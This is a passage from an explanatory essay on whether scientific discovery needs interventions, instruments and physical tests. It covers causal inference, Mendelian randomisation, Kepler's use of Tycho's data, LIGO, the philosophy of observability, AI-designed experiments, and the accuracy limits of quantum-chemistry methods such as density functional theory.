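Cells break at least two of these assumptions, since they are full of feedback and nobody can measure everything in them. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N single-variable experiments or 2 × log₂(N) larger ones would still be enough if hidden variables are present. For 1,000 variables, that means 1,000 single-variable experiments or about 20 larger ones. These totals leave out the number of samples each experiment needs, which can be the larger burden in practice.

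The worst case may also be unusual. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) covers random networks in which researchers intervene on randomly chosen single variables. It allows hidden common causes, provided that changing a variable always produces a detectable shift in everything downstream of it. In dense networks, where any two variables have a fixed chance of being linked, the expected share of links whose direction the method gets wrong shrinks towards zero as the network grows. In sparse networks, where the number of links grows only as fast as the number of variables, the share of errors becomes predictable but needn't disappear. Gene networks are usually closer to the sparse kind.

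### When observation is enough

Researchers can do without a new experiment if they already know enough about the causes. In the drug example, suppose they know that doctors look only at blood pressure when deciding whom to treat, and that otherwise the choice has nothing to do with a patient's chances. They can then compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure, and average the results over the whole population. In Pearl's notation, with Z for blood pressure:

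P(Y | do(X)) = the sum, over each value z, of P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

About 24% of the patients have high blood pressure. Among them, 100% of those who took the drug survived, compared with 70% of those who did not take it. Among the other patients, the survival rates are 1.6% with the drug and 30.7% without it. Averaging these rates, weighted by the share of patients in each group, gives 25% survival with the drug and 40% without it, the same as an experiment would have found. The researchers did not need to measure resistance, because it influenced the doctors only through blood pressure.

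But the formula gives the right answer only if the assumption about the doctors is right, and the records can't confirm that. Pearl makes this point about a diagram with the same three arrows. Every pair of variables is linked, so the diagram implies no independence that anyone could check. The researchers would have to support the assumption some other way, perhaps by asking the doctors or reading the hospital's rules. For a chemical reaction in a cell, there are no such rules to read, and the knowledge usually comes from earlier experiments.

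Natural experiments need less knowledge of this kind. Mendelian randomisation, for example, relies on parents passing on one of their two copies of each gene more or less at random. Suppose a gene variant raises the level of protein X by 0.5 on average. If model A is right, people with the variant will also have 0.4 more of Y, and dividing 0.4 by 0.5 recovers the true effect of 0.8. If model B is right, or if a hidden cause drives both proteins, they will have no more Y than anyone else.

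Alcohol is a well-known case in which genetic evidence contradicted a simple comparison of drinkers and non-drinkers. In a cohort of about 500,000 Chinese adults, moderate drinkers had fewer strokes than people who didn't drink, which might suggest that a little alcohol is protective. But some people in East Asia have a gene variant that makes drinking unpleasant, because their bodies are slow to clear a toxic product of alcohol. The more the men's genes disposed them to drink, the more strokes they had, with no sign of a benefit from moderate drinking. The non-drinkers probably had more strokes than moderate drinkers because many were already ill, and had given up alcohol or never started for that reason.

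This method makes three assumptions. The variant must affect drinking, which is easy to check. It mustn't be more common in groups that have more strokes for other reasons, such as people from a particular region. It must also affect strokes only through drinking. The Chinese data offer a partial check on this last assumption, because women in the cohort rarely drank whatever their genes, and the same variants made no difference to their risk of stroke. The other reason to believe it is that biochemists have learned from laboratory experiments what the gene does, so even this observational result draws on earlier interventions. The method also works only for variables that inherited variants affect, and no variant mimics a molecule that no one has made yet.

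The shape of the noise is sometimes enough to reveal the direction of an effect. Ibeling and Icard cite a result that observation alone can identify the whole model if all effects are linear, there are no hidden common causes and the noise isn't Gaussian. For example, if coin tosses replace the Gaussian variables in model A, X is +1 or −1 and the noise is +0.6 or −0.6. Y is still 0.8X plus the noise, and the variances and the correlation are unchanged, but Y now has four equally likely values: 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4.

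Under model B, X equals 0.8Y plus noise that doesn't depend on Y. When Y is 1.4, X is always 1, so the noise would have to be 1 − 1.12 = −0.12. When Y is 0.2, X is again 1, so the noise would have to be 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. The noise would therefore depend on Y, which rules out model B. If the variables were Gaussian, the noise would not depend on Y, and the two directions would look identical.

The clue works only if the assumptions hold. A hidden cause could produce the same four combinations of X and Y without either variable affecting the other. Researchers can partly check for linearity and independent noise, because if neither direction fits, at least one assumption must be wrong. But they can't, in general, check for hidden causes this way. To be confident there are none, they have to know the system or have tried changing it.

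### What it saves to choose the data

Interventions also let the experimenter choose what to test. Suppose a solution turns cloudy once the concentration of an additive passes a threshold somewhere between 0 and 1. A chemist can locate the threshold to within 0.001 by testing 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and continuing to halve the range. After ten tests, the range is 1/1,024 wide.

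Suppose instead that she can only use records of solutions that other people mixed at random concentrations. With n records, the gap in concentration between the strongest clear solution and the weakest cloudy one is about 2/n on average. To get it down to 0.001, she would need around 2,000 records. For a precision of one in a million, she would need 20 tests of her own or around two million records.

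The saving isn't always so large. If exactly one of 1,000 compounds works and each test covers only one compound, no strategy can do much better than working through the list. A chemist who could mix many compounds in one test might halve the list each time, but the compounds might interfere with each other. The fastest method also depends on the equipment. Halving the range takes ten rounds because each test depends on the last result, while a laboratory that could run 1,000 tests at once would finish in one round.

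Choosing data isn't the same as intervening. An astronomer chooses observations by deciding where to point a telescope, and a programmer can choose which cases to simulate. This kind of saving also doesn't show that experiments are necessary in principle, since the 2,000 records do contain the answer. It does affect whether experiments are necessary now and how quickly discoveries can be made.

Some problems that are practically impossible to solve by observation alone are easy with intervention. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states. It reads a string of symbols, changing state with each one, and then accepts or rejects the string. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin showed how to learn any such machine efficiently with two kinds of question. The learner can ask whether the machine accepts a particular string, and can propose a complete description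 of the machine and be told either that it is correct or a string on which it fails. If two strings lead to the same state, adding the same ending to both always gives the same result, so the learner can tell states apart by finding endings that give different results.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant then studied a learner that sees only random strings labelled "accepted" or "rejected". They proved in 1989 that if such a learner could always predict new labels even slightly better than chance in a reasonable time, it could also break widely used codes. These include RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Few people believe an ordinary computer can factor them efficiently.

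The obstacle here, unlike the one in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, is the amount of computation needed. A moderate number of random strings contains enough information to pick out a good description of the machine, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power could find it without Angluin's questions. That reasoner still couldn't tell model A from model B without intervening or knowing something more. Kearns and Valiant's result also concerns the hardest machines, and natural systems may be easier.

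### Expected information gain

Experimenters can calculate in advance how much a test is likely to teach them. They start from the entropy of their beliefs, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(M) = −(the sum, over each model m, of P(m) × log₂ P(m))

Two equally likely models give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain of an experiment e is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards, over all the results y that might occur:

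EIG(e) = H(M) − the sum, over each y, of P(y | e) × H(M | y, e)

This is also the average Bayesian surprise the results would produce. If models A and B are equally likely, measuring more people, even a million more, has an expected gain of zero. Setting one person's X to 2 has an expected gain of about half a bit, because the likely values of Y under the two models still overlap. Setting X to 10 would have an expected gain of almost one bit, if the person could survive it and the equations still held at that value.

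Eberhardt and colleagues cite two 2001 papers, one by Kevin Murphy and one by Simon Tong and Daphne Koller, on how to choose the single most informative intervention on a causal network. The expected information gain is calculated only over the models on the experimenter's list, so if the true model is missing, the intervention with the highest expected gain may be a poor choice. The calculation can also be very hard when there are many models and many possible results.

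### Learning from other people's interventions

An AI system trained on text has more than raw observations to learn from, because people have written down what happened when they intervened. Duraisamy states that knowledge of interventions can't come from static data, which seems right for a table of protein levels but not for a library that includes reports of experiments.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a "loop hole" in the theorem. Their example is that altitude affects temperature. A researcher could infer this from measurements in many mountain ranges, given assumptions like linear effects and non-Gaussian noise. A language model can get the same fact from Wikipedia. They describe such text as coming from a "meta" causal model, whose variables include facts about other causal models. A system that learns only correlations between words can therefore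 pick up correct statements about causes, but also false ones, because texts contain both. They argue that language models merely recite causal knowledge and "cannot be causal", and report that the models of the time were not very good at reciting it.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system could learn how to experiment from records of someone else's experiments, and reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained a neural network only to predict an expert's next move in a simulated world with five variables, whose causal links changed in every round. The network never took actions of its own during training. In the records it learned from, the expert first intervened on each variable in turn, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

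D never affected E, directly or indirectly, in the training rounds. The researchers then tested the network in worlds where E depended mainly on D, or on a chain of causes that passed through D. The network ran its own experiments, found the new link, and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever earlier action had given the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, the network also learned to experiment only on those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

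They also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. In each puzzle, the model had to find out which feature mattered (colour, shape or texture) by changing objects and seeing which ones earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever mattered. The model could then solve puzzles in which the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

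This is evidence against the claim that such models can only recite, since the link from D to E appeared nowhere in the training data. The evidence is modest because the artificial worlds were small, with no feedback and few possible actions, and the researchers had picked the language model's examples for how well they worked. Both papers also predate the much more capable models of 2026, so the weak answers that Zečević and colleagues recorded are little evidence about current systems, though the theorem doesn't depend on how good the model is.

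The network still had to experiment to learn the new link. Lampinen and colleagues found that when it could only observe the test worlds, it could no longer work out their causal structure reliably. It had learned a method from other people's interventions, but it had to apply that method to each new world.

Existing reports can sometimes answer a new question without a new experiment. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, note that under the right conditions, researchers may be able to compute the effect of an action from past interventions or from passive data. For example, if one experiment shows that raising X by 1 raises M by 0.5, and another shows that raising M by 1 raises Y by 0.4, then raising X by 1 should raise Y by 0.2. That assumes the effects are linear, the two experiments studied similar populations, and X affects Y only through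 M. Swanson's hypothesis about fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome rested on a similar chain but still needed a trial, because fish oil might also have affected the patients' circulation in some other way.

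## Whether science needs instruments beyond the human senses

The need for instruments is separate from the need for intervention, so it requires its own argument. A trial of fish oil is an intervention, but it doesn't need an instrument, because patients can feel when their fingers go numb. Gregor Mendel found the rules of inheritance he published in 1866 by crossing pea plants and counting the results by eye. In one experiment he got 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, close to three to one. Astronomers, by contrast, can hardly ever change what they study, but they have learned most of what they know through telescopes and other detectors.

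### Signals that never reach a sensor

The argument has two premises. The first is that data can teach a reasoner about something only if that thing makes a difference to the data. If some evidence is equally likely whether or not a hypothesis is true, Bayes' rule leaves the probability of the hypothesis where it was. Information theory has a more general version, the data processing inequality:

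I(W; C) ≤ I(W; D)

W is the state of the world, D is all the data a reasoner has (including any knowledge it started with), and C is whatever it concludes. I is the number of bits one variable carries about another. Thinking turns D into C, but it can't add information about the world that D lacked.

The second premise is that some things have no effect that human senses can detect. If so, a reasoner with only those senses can't learn about them, however clever it is.

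The first premise is a theorem, but the second is false surprisingly often, because things too small or faint to sense can have effects large enough to sense. In the 1770s Benjamin Franklin poured a teaspoonful of oil onto a pond in London, and it calmed about half an acre of water. If the spoon held 4 millilitres and the oil covered 2,000 square metres, the layer was 2 nanometres thick, roughly the length of an oil molecule and about 50,000 times smaller than the smallest thing the eye can see. Franklin didn't do this calculation, and using it to estimate the size of a molecule requires assuming that the oil spread until it was one molecule thick. During the cholera epidemic of 1854, John Snow found that deaths were about eight times as common in London houses supplied by one water company as in those supplied by another. He concluded that something in the water carried the disease, three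 decades before Robert Koch identified the bacterium.

A theory can also predict things that nobody has sensed, but the prediction may be wrong. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, recounts the case of neutrinos, particles that come from the Sun and pass through people unnoticed. In the 1960s physicists calculated how many should reach the Earth. Raymond Davis then built a detector deep in a mine and found only about a third of that number. The rest had changed into types that his detector couldn't register, a change that the accepted theory didn't allow for. Without a detector, nobody would have known about the shortfall.

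### Kepler and the eight arcminutes

The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for decades before anyone pointed a telescope at the sky. He could see Mars with the naked eye but couldn't judge its position accurately, so he built large instruments for measuring angles. One was a wall-mounted brass quadrant with a radius of about 2 metres. On an arc of that size, one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) takes up 0.6 mm, which a person can read. On a hand-held instrument with a radius of 20 cm, it would take up 0.06 mm. Tycho's best measurements were accurate to 1 or 2 arcminutes, compared with about 10 for the ancient astronomer Ptolemy.

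Johannes Kepler took over the records when Tycho died in 1601. He tried to explain the motion of Mars with a circular orbit, but the best version that also gave reasonable distances put the planet up to 8 arcminutes (about a quarter of the width of the full Moon) from where Tycho had seen it. Kepler wrote that Ptolemy could have ignored such an error, but he himself could not, because Tycho's observations were too good. He eventually settled on an ellipse, which for Mars is only about 0.4% narrower than it is long.

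Suppose that measurement errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of σ. If one theory predicts the recorded position exactly and another misses it by 8 arcminutes, the measurement favours the first by a factor of:

e^(8² / 2σ²)

The factor is about 3,000 with Tycho's errors (σ = 2) but only about 1.4 with Ptolemy's (σ = 10), which is almost no evidence.

More data can sometimes make up for a poor instrument. Twenty-five independent measurements with errors of 10 arcminutes would favour the better theory by the same factor of 3,000. But this works only if the errors are random. If a quadrant hangs slightly crooked, every reading will be wrong in the same direction, and averaging won't remove the error. Reasoning can remove some errors of this kind. Tycho, for example, knew that air bends starlight near the horizon and corrected for it.

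Kepler also learned more from the records than Tycho had. Mars returns to the same point in its orbit every 687 days, but by then the Earth is somewhere else. Two sightings 687 days apart therefore give two lines that cross at Mars, and Kepler used such pairs to work out distances that nobody had measured directly. He could do this with existing observations because they were accurate enough. Tycho's errors would still have hidden the oddity in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, that later supported general relativity.

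### What LIGO can detect

LIGO is a pair of instruments in Washington State and Louisiana that detect gravitational waves, the slight stretching and squeezing of space that Einstein predicted in 1916. Each instrument has two 4 km arms at right angles. A laser beam splits in two, each half bounces back and forth along one arm, and the two halves almost cancel when they meet again. A gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, which changes how well the two halves of the beam cancel.

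Physicists describe the strength of a wave by its strain, the change in length divided by the length. The first wave that LIGO detected had a strain of about 10⁻²¹, so the difference in length between the arms was:

10⁻²¹ × 4,000 m = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m

This is about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) puts the detectors' precision at a ten-thousandth of a proton's width.

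No human sense is nearly sensitive enough to detect the change in LIGO's arms. The quietest sounds that people can hear move the eardrum by about 10⁻¹¹ metres, which is less than the width of an atom but over two million times that change. A gravitational wave would change the width of an eardrum by only about 10⁻²³ metres, because it stretches short things less than long ones.

The signal arrived on 14 September 2015, when both detectors recorded the same pattern, lasting a fifth of a second, about 7 milliseconds apart. It came from two black holes that had merged over a billion light years away. The researchers estimated how often noise alone would produce such a match by shifting one detector's record in time relative to the other's, so that any matches had to be accidental. Their estimate was less than once in 200,000 years. A better reasoner might have improved on this analysis, but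 it would still have needed the recordings. An earlier version of LIGO had run from 2002 to 2010 without detecting any gravitational waves.

Physicists already had indirect evidence of gravitational waves. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor found two neutron stars orbiting each other, and the orbit turned out to be shrinking at the rate general relativity predicts if gravitational waves carry energy away. But the human senses could not have detected this evidence either. Hulse and Taylor discovered the stars with a radio telescope 305 metres wide.

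A science that can't experiment on its subject may still depend on experiments on its instruments. Researchers at LIGO can only observe black hole collisions, since nobody can cause them, but they push the detector's mirrors by known amounts with a separate laser to learn how the output responds. In 2010 a few of them secretly moved the mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave, and their colleagues spent months analysing the signal before learning it was fake.

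### Krauss's count of major discoveries

Two examples can't show how often discoveries depend on instruments. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) covers 761 major discoveries: all 533 that won Nobel Prizes in the sciences and economics from 1901 to 2022, and 228 others from seven books on the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries.

Krauss classified each discovery based on its main publication. A discovery counted as using observation if the study described collecting data by eyesight, and as using experimentation if the scientists ran an experiment. It counted as using a "sophisticated" method or instrument if the scientists relied on something complex that extends the mind or the senses.

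| | All 761 discoveries | 533 Nobel discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Used observation | 94% | 95% |
| Used an experiment | 75% | 82% |
| Used neither | 6% | 5% |
| Used a sophisticated method or instrument | 100% | 100% |

All the discoveries that used an experiment also used observation, so about 19% used observation alone.

Krauss counts mathematics and statistics as sophisticated methods, so the 100% figure does not show that every discovery needed a physical instrument. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes qualifies, for example, although it required no measuring device. Statistical methods appear in 62% of the discoveries.

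The figure for experiments is probably too low, because it leaves out experiments that discoverers relied on but didn't do themselves. Krauss lists the double helix as a discovery made without an experiment, but James Watson and Francis Crick relied on Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images. Franklin had intervened before measuring, by changing the humidity around DNA fibres to switch them between two forms and then photographing each. Krauss also lists Einstein's law of the photoelectric effect, which explained results from Philipp Lenard's laboratory three years earlier.

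A sample of only successes also can't show that instruments make success more likely. If every chemist uses a spectrometer, every discovery and every failure in chemistry will involve one. To measure the difference, Krauss would need to know how often scientists with and without a given instrument tried and failed. His sample is better suited to testing whether something is necessary, because a single exception refutes such a claim. It shows that a major discovery need not involve new observations by the discoverer, since 6% of those in the sample didn't.

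Krauss (2026) compares 149 methods and tools that won Nobel Prizes with the other 384 winning discoveries. He also examines the ten tools that later prizewinners used most, including X-ray diffraction, the electron microscope and the centrifuge. Their inventors were usually trying to get past a limit of an existing tool, and they worked by building and testing. Six of the ten cost less than $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices. Ernest Lawrence's first particle accelerator cost about $467. These figures cover only first prototypes, though, and Lawrence's could not have been used to detect a Higgs boson. Krauss reaches similar conclusions about whole disciplines in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (2025), which traces more than 350 of them to the methods that started them. Both studies share the weakness of starting from successes.

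### Whether ideas or tools drive science

Krauss's work is part of an older dispute. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists work within a shared framework, a paradigm, until too many results fail to fit it, and that a revolution happens when they adopt new concepts. He thought that new instruments mostly made work within a paradigm more precise. Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) instead told the history of particle physics through its detectors. In *Practice All the Way Down*, Galison traces Kuhn's view partly to Kuhn's early career as a physicist. Kuhn did theoretical work on jamming radar and on the properties of metals, but never worked with the new instruments that were then changing physics.

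The physicist Freeman Dyson sided mainly with Galison. He counted about twenty revolutions driven by tools in the past 500 years, and seven driven by concepts. He returned to the question in *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?* (2012). According to Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, his view was that tools drive revolutions at least as much as ideas do.

Parker (2018), in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, disagrees with Dyson about what changes scientists' concepts. His main example is optogenetics, a technique for switching nerve cells on and off with light. In one celebrated study, researchers used it to find cells that control thirst, but the cells were in a part of the brain that scientists had linked to drinking since at least 1970. Parker quotes Ed Boyden, who helped develop the technique, as saying it hadn't yet caused a major paradigm shift. But Parker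 follows Kuhn in counting something as a revolution only if it replaces old concepts with incompatible ones, which rules out most new tools almost by definition. He also calls new tools vital to research, so he and Dyson agree that science needs instruments.

Nobel Prizes give some idea of how theory relates to detection. Schindler examined the 71 achievements honoured by the physics prize from 1972 to 2024. Of these, 27 were instruments or techniques, and 33 were discoveries of a new kind of thing or a new property. In 19 of the 33, the observation came first, and physicists explained it a median of one year later. In the other 14, theory came first, and the observation followed a median of 38 years later. Schindler suggests that the wait was long because the necessary experiments were hard to build, though he adds that prize committees may favour difficult experiments.

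In at least one of the 19 cases, theorists had already predicted what the instrument found. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson discovered the faint microwave glow left over from the big bang by accident in 1965, unaware that physicists had worked out in the 1940s that it should exist. A machine that had searched all the physics journals might have shown them what to look for, and perhaps prompted somebody to look sooner, but it could not have confirmed that the glow existed without a measurement.

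### Belief in things that only instruments detect

Some philosophers accept that science uses instruments but doubt that these justify belief in things nobody can see. Bas van Fraassen made the best-known case for this view in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He argued that science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. On his view, a scientist can accept and use a theory of electrons without believing that electrons exist.

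Van Fraassen calls something observable if a person could perceive it unaided in the right circumstances. Jupiter's moons are observable because an astronaut could go and look at them, but an electron is not, because a person couldn't see one from any position. He contrasts the trail that a particle leaves in a detector with the vapour trail of a jet. Someone who sees the vapour trail could in principle get close enough to see the jet, but no one could get close enough to see the particle.

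His argument is partly about risk. A true theory must be empirically adequate, so a theory can't be more likely to be true than to be empirically adequate. If two theories agree about everything observable, no observation could favour one over the other. Believing in electrons adds a risk of being wrong, and he thinks no experience could expose the mistake.

Ian Hacking replied in the early 1980s that scientists trust microscopes because of what they can do with them. In his example, a technician draws a grid with a letter in each square, shrinks it photographically until it is invisible, and makes a metal copy. Under a microscope, the grid and the letters reappear. Hacking thought it absurd to doubt that the tiny grid was real when people had made it that way on purpose. He also described small dense bodies in blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. These bodies appear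 in the same arrangement under an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments work by quite different physical processes, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

Van Fraassen answered that the grid argument assumes what it is meant to prove, that the shrinking process made a tiny grid. He also pointed out that people adjust instruments until their results match, so we should expect some agreement. This second point is fair, but it doesn't explain why microscopes give matching results for samples that nobody had examined when the microscopes were adjusted.

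Paul Humphreys argued in *Extending Ourselves* (2004) that people can check an instrument where it and the senses both work, and then extend their trust to where only the instrument works. In 1609 Galileo used his telescope to show Venetian senators ships approaching the harbour two hours before anyone could see them with the naked eye. The senators could check the telescope by waiting for the ships to come into view. People can check a light microscope against the eye in the same way, and an electron microscope against a light microscope. An instrument might still go wrong just beyond the range where anyone can check it, so the argument is stronger when several independent instruments cover the same range.

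Even if van Fraassen is right, science still needs instruments. The reading on an instrument's screen is observable, and an empirically adequate theory has to predict it correctly. Physicists who doubted that gravitational waves exist would still need LIGO to find out whether general relativity correctly predicts its readings.

### What counts as observable for a machine

Van Fraassen ties "observable" to the limits of the human body, which he treats as one kind of measuring device. The philosopher Paul Churchland objected in 1985 by imagining people born with an electron microscope in place of one eye. On van Fraassen's view, they would apparently be entitled to believe in viruses, while we, looking at the same images on a screen, would not.

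AI systems can realistically have senses that people lack. Many phone cameras already register the infrared flash of a television remote control, which people can't see, and an AI could take its input directly from a radio telescope or a mass spectrometer. All its sensors are manufactured, so it has no unaided senses to contrast with instruments. If "observable" means whatever a reasoner's own sensors register, an AI connected to LIGO observes gravitational waves. If it means what humans can perceive, then what counts as observational evidence for the AI depends on human biology.

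Bayes' rule avoids the problem because it weighs a reading only by how much more likely the reading is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. That ratio depends on how reliable the sensor is, whether it is a retina or a silicon chip. But reliability may be harder for a machine to check, because it can only compare one device with another or rely on people's reports that a device works, while a person can compare a telescope with her own eyes.

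So an AI needs sensors that respond to whatever it is trying to learn about, or records from someone else's sensors. These sensors don't necessarily have to go beyond the human senses. A system with only a webcam can't feel heat or smell gas, which a person can do.

### Instruments designed by AI

AI systems can also help design better instruments. The physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues write programs in which a simulator calculates what an arrangement of lasers, mirrors, crystals and detectors would do, and a search algorithm changes the arrangement until the simulated result improves.

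Some of the resulting designs in quantum optics have worked in the laboratory. In 2018 a group in Vienna that included Krenn built a set-up found by his program Melvin. It entangled three photons, linking their properties in a way classical physics can't explain. Each photon had three possible levels instead of the usual two. In 2020 physicists demonstrated another method of entangling photons, derived in 2017 from a computer-designed solution.

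Krenn and Champion report that it usually takes weeks to understand why such a solution works. In 2021, Krenn's group therefore introduced Theseus, a program that represents each experiment as a graph and removes unnecessary parts. Physicists can usually understand the simplified designs at once. In one case, they saw how a solution for two-level particles worked and extended it to particles with more levels.

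Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used the approach to design successors to LIGO. They published more than 50 designs that outperformed the planned next generation of detectors in their simulations, under realistic constraints. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) uses neural networks in place of the simulator and cites related work on designing super-resolution microscopes.

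The gravitational-wave designs so far exist only in simulation. The simulator can account only for the sources of noise that its programmers included, so a real detector might perform worse. Testing these designs is also much harder than testing one in quantum optics. A laboratory can assemble a new photon experiment on a table, largely from standard parts, but a detector like LIGO needs kilometres of vacuum pipe.

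## Where calculation and simulation can replace physical tests

A simulator like the one behind Krenn's detector designs can miss effects that matter in reality. A simulation that started from the basic laws of physics and left nothing out would avoid that risk. The known laws fit on a postcard, and some people conclude that science needs experiments only to find the laws. After that, they argue, a large enough computer could work out the result of any experiment, so doing the experiment only saves computation.

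Chemistry is a good test of this argument because physicists already know the relevant laws. Molecules consist of nuclei and electrons that interact electrically, and the Schrödinger equation describes how they behave. Laughlin and Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, accept that the equation covers almost everything on a human scale, and that accurate solutions for small molecules match experiments in minute detail. But they say that no computer, present or future, can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles.

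### Why exact calculation grows so fast

A solution of the Schrödinger equation, called a wave function, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. If we divide the space around a molecule into a coarse grid of 1,000 cells, one electron takes 1,000 numbers. Two electrons take 1,000 × 1,000, because the chance of finding one in a given cell depends on where the other is. For k electrons the total is 1,000 to the power of k, so 27 electrons would take 10⁸¹ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

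Chemists use a more economical description. They choose a set of orbitals, which are standard shapes for an electron's cloud, and then combine every possible way of placing the electrons in them. For n electrons and m orbitals, the number of combinations is:

m! / [n! × (m − n)!]

*Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (Shayit, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports such a calculation for a single magnesium atom, with 12 electrons in 100 orbitals and about 10¹⁵ combinations. It was the largest calculation of its kind at the time. It took 8.6 hours on 1,500 machines of a supercomputer, even with a compression method that cut the storage from 112 petabytes to less than half a petabyte. Two magnesium atoms treated the same way would have 24 electrons in 200 orbitals, or about 6 × 10³⁰ combinations.

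Chemists rarely need an exact answer, though. Chan (2024), in *Quantum chemistry, classical heuristics, and quantum advantage*, points out that distant parts of a molecule usually have little effect on each other, which is why chemists can talk about an atom or a group of atoms as if it were the same thing in different molecules. A calculation can therefore treat nearby electrons carefully and distant ones roughly, so that the computation needed grows far more slowly with the size of the molecule. Useful calculations may still be possible, then, even though exponential growth rules out exact ones for all but the smallest systems. The remaining questions are how accurate the approximations are and how to check them.

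### Density functional theory and its errors

The most widely used approximation is density functional theory (DFT). It replaces the wave function with the electron density ρ, which is just the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point in space. However many electrons there are, the density depends on only three coordinates. Physicists proved in the 1960s that the density is enough, in principle, to determine the lowest energy of the electrons exactly. In the usual form of the theory, the energy has four parts:

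E[ρ] = T[ρ] + V[ρ] + J[ρ] + E_xc[ρ]

T is the kinetic energy that the electrons would have if they didn't repel each other but had the same density. V is their attraction to the nuclei, and J is the repulsion between different parts of the electron cloud. E_xc, the exchange-correlation functional, covers everything else, including the way electrons avoid one another. It is the same for all molecules, but nobody knows its exact form. Chemists choose among hundreds of approximations to it, also called functionals. With the faster ones, computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice as large takes about eight times as long.

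Chemists usually want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), because small errors in energy become large errors in speed. A reaction has to get over an energy barrier, and its rate is proportional to:

e^(−barrier / RT)

RT, a measure of the available heat energy, is about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature. An error of 1.4 kcal/mol in the energy barrier therefore changes the predicted reaction rate by a factor of e^(1.4 / 0.59), or about ten.

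The common functionals don't reach that accuracy in general. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare several on a standard collection of 55 test sets. The weighted average error is 6.4 kcal/mol for B3LYP, one of the most popular functionals, and 3.2 kcal/mol for ωB97M-V, the best of the established ones they list. They say that computer searches for new molecules and materials therefore often send laboratories too many candidates, and that a large fraction fail.

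Success on a small test set can also mislead. In *Revisiting a large and diverse data set for barrier heights*, Liu, Spiekermann and colleagues (2025) discuss a functional with a typical error of 2.3 kcal/mol on 206 reaction barriers, but 5.3 on nearly 12,000 reactions. They trace the difference partly to how the earlier calculations were set up, and partly to reactions whose electrons influence each other unusually strongly. They also recommend a check that takes fairly little computation and identifies many of these reactions in advance, so a chemist can sometimes tell from the calculation itself that it is unreliable.

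Errors can also cancel. In *Accuracy of theoretical catalysis from a model of iron-catalyzed ammonia synthesis*, Kepp found that many functionals give the right overall energy for making ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, but popular ones are wrong by about 100 kJ/mol (24 kcal/mol) on many of the individual steps. Someone who checked only the overall energy would trust the method and could then try to speed up the wrong step.

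When functionals disagree, a more accurate calculation may show which is right without a laboratory experiment. In *Understanding DFT uncertainties for more reliable reactivity predictions*, Laczkó, Pápai and Nagy studied three organic reactions on which respected functionals disagreed by 8 to 13 kcal/mol. An 8 kcal/mol difference in a reaction barrier would change the predicted rate by a factor of about 700,000. To find out which functionals were right, the researchers used coupled cluster, a method that takes more computation but is accurate to about 1 kcal/mol for suitable molecules. The largest structure took about half a day on 16 processor cores.

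Luise and colleagues, who work mostly at Microsoft, went further and trained a neural network called Skala to serve as the exchange-correlation functional. Its training data were about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from computationally demanding quantum-mechanical calculations instead of laboratory measurements. Its average error on the 55 test sets is 2.8 kcal/mol, and it needs roughly as much computing time as the faster functionals. For the energy needed to pull small molecules apart into atoms, the error is 0.9 kcal/mol, excluding molecules of a kind missing from its training data.

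This is the best evidence for the postcard argument, since the training data were computed from the equations. But Skala has an average error of 12.7 kcal/mol on a test set designed around a known weakness of DFT, in which an electron wrongly repels itself. And chemists trust the computationally demanding methods partly because they have compared them with experiments on many small molecules.

### What the laws leave out

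Even a perfect functional wouldn't be enough to predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. Chan says that DFT usually gives the electrons' energy accurately enough for this. But the drug, the protein and the surrounding water keep moving, and the binding strength is a small difference between two large effects, one of energy and one of disorder. A calculation would have to follow the atoms for about 100 nanoseconds, or around 100 million steps. To finish in about a day, it would have to complete each step in about a thousandth of a second, far less time than DFT needs.

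Machine-learned interatomic potentials are a way round this. Researchers run DFT on many arrangements of atoms, then train a neural network to predict the energy and forces directly from the positions. The network can be thousands of times faster than DFT. In 2025, Meta and its partners released OMol25, a training set of more than 100 million DFT calculations that took about six billion processor-hours. The calculations used the ωB97M-V functional, so a network that reproduced them perfectly would still have that functional's average error of about 3 kcal/mol on Luise and colleagues' tests.

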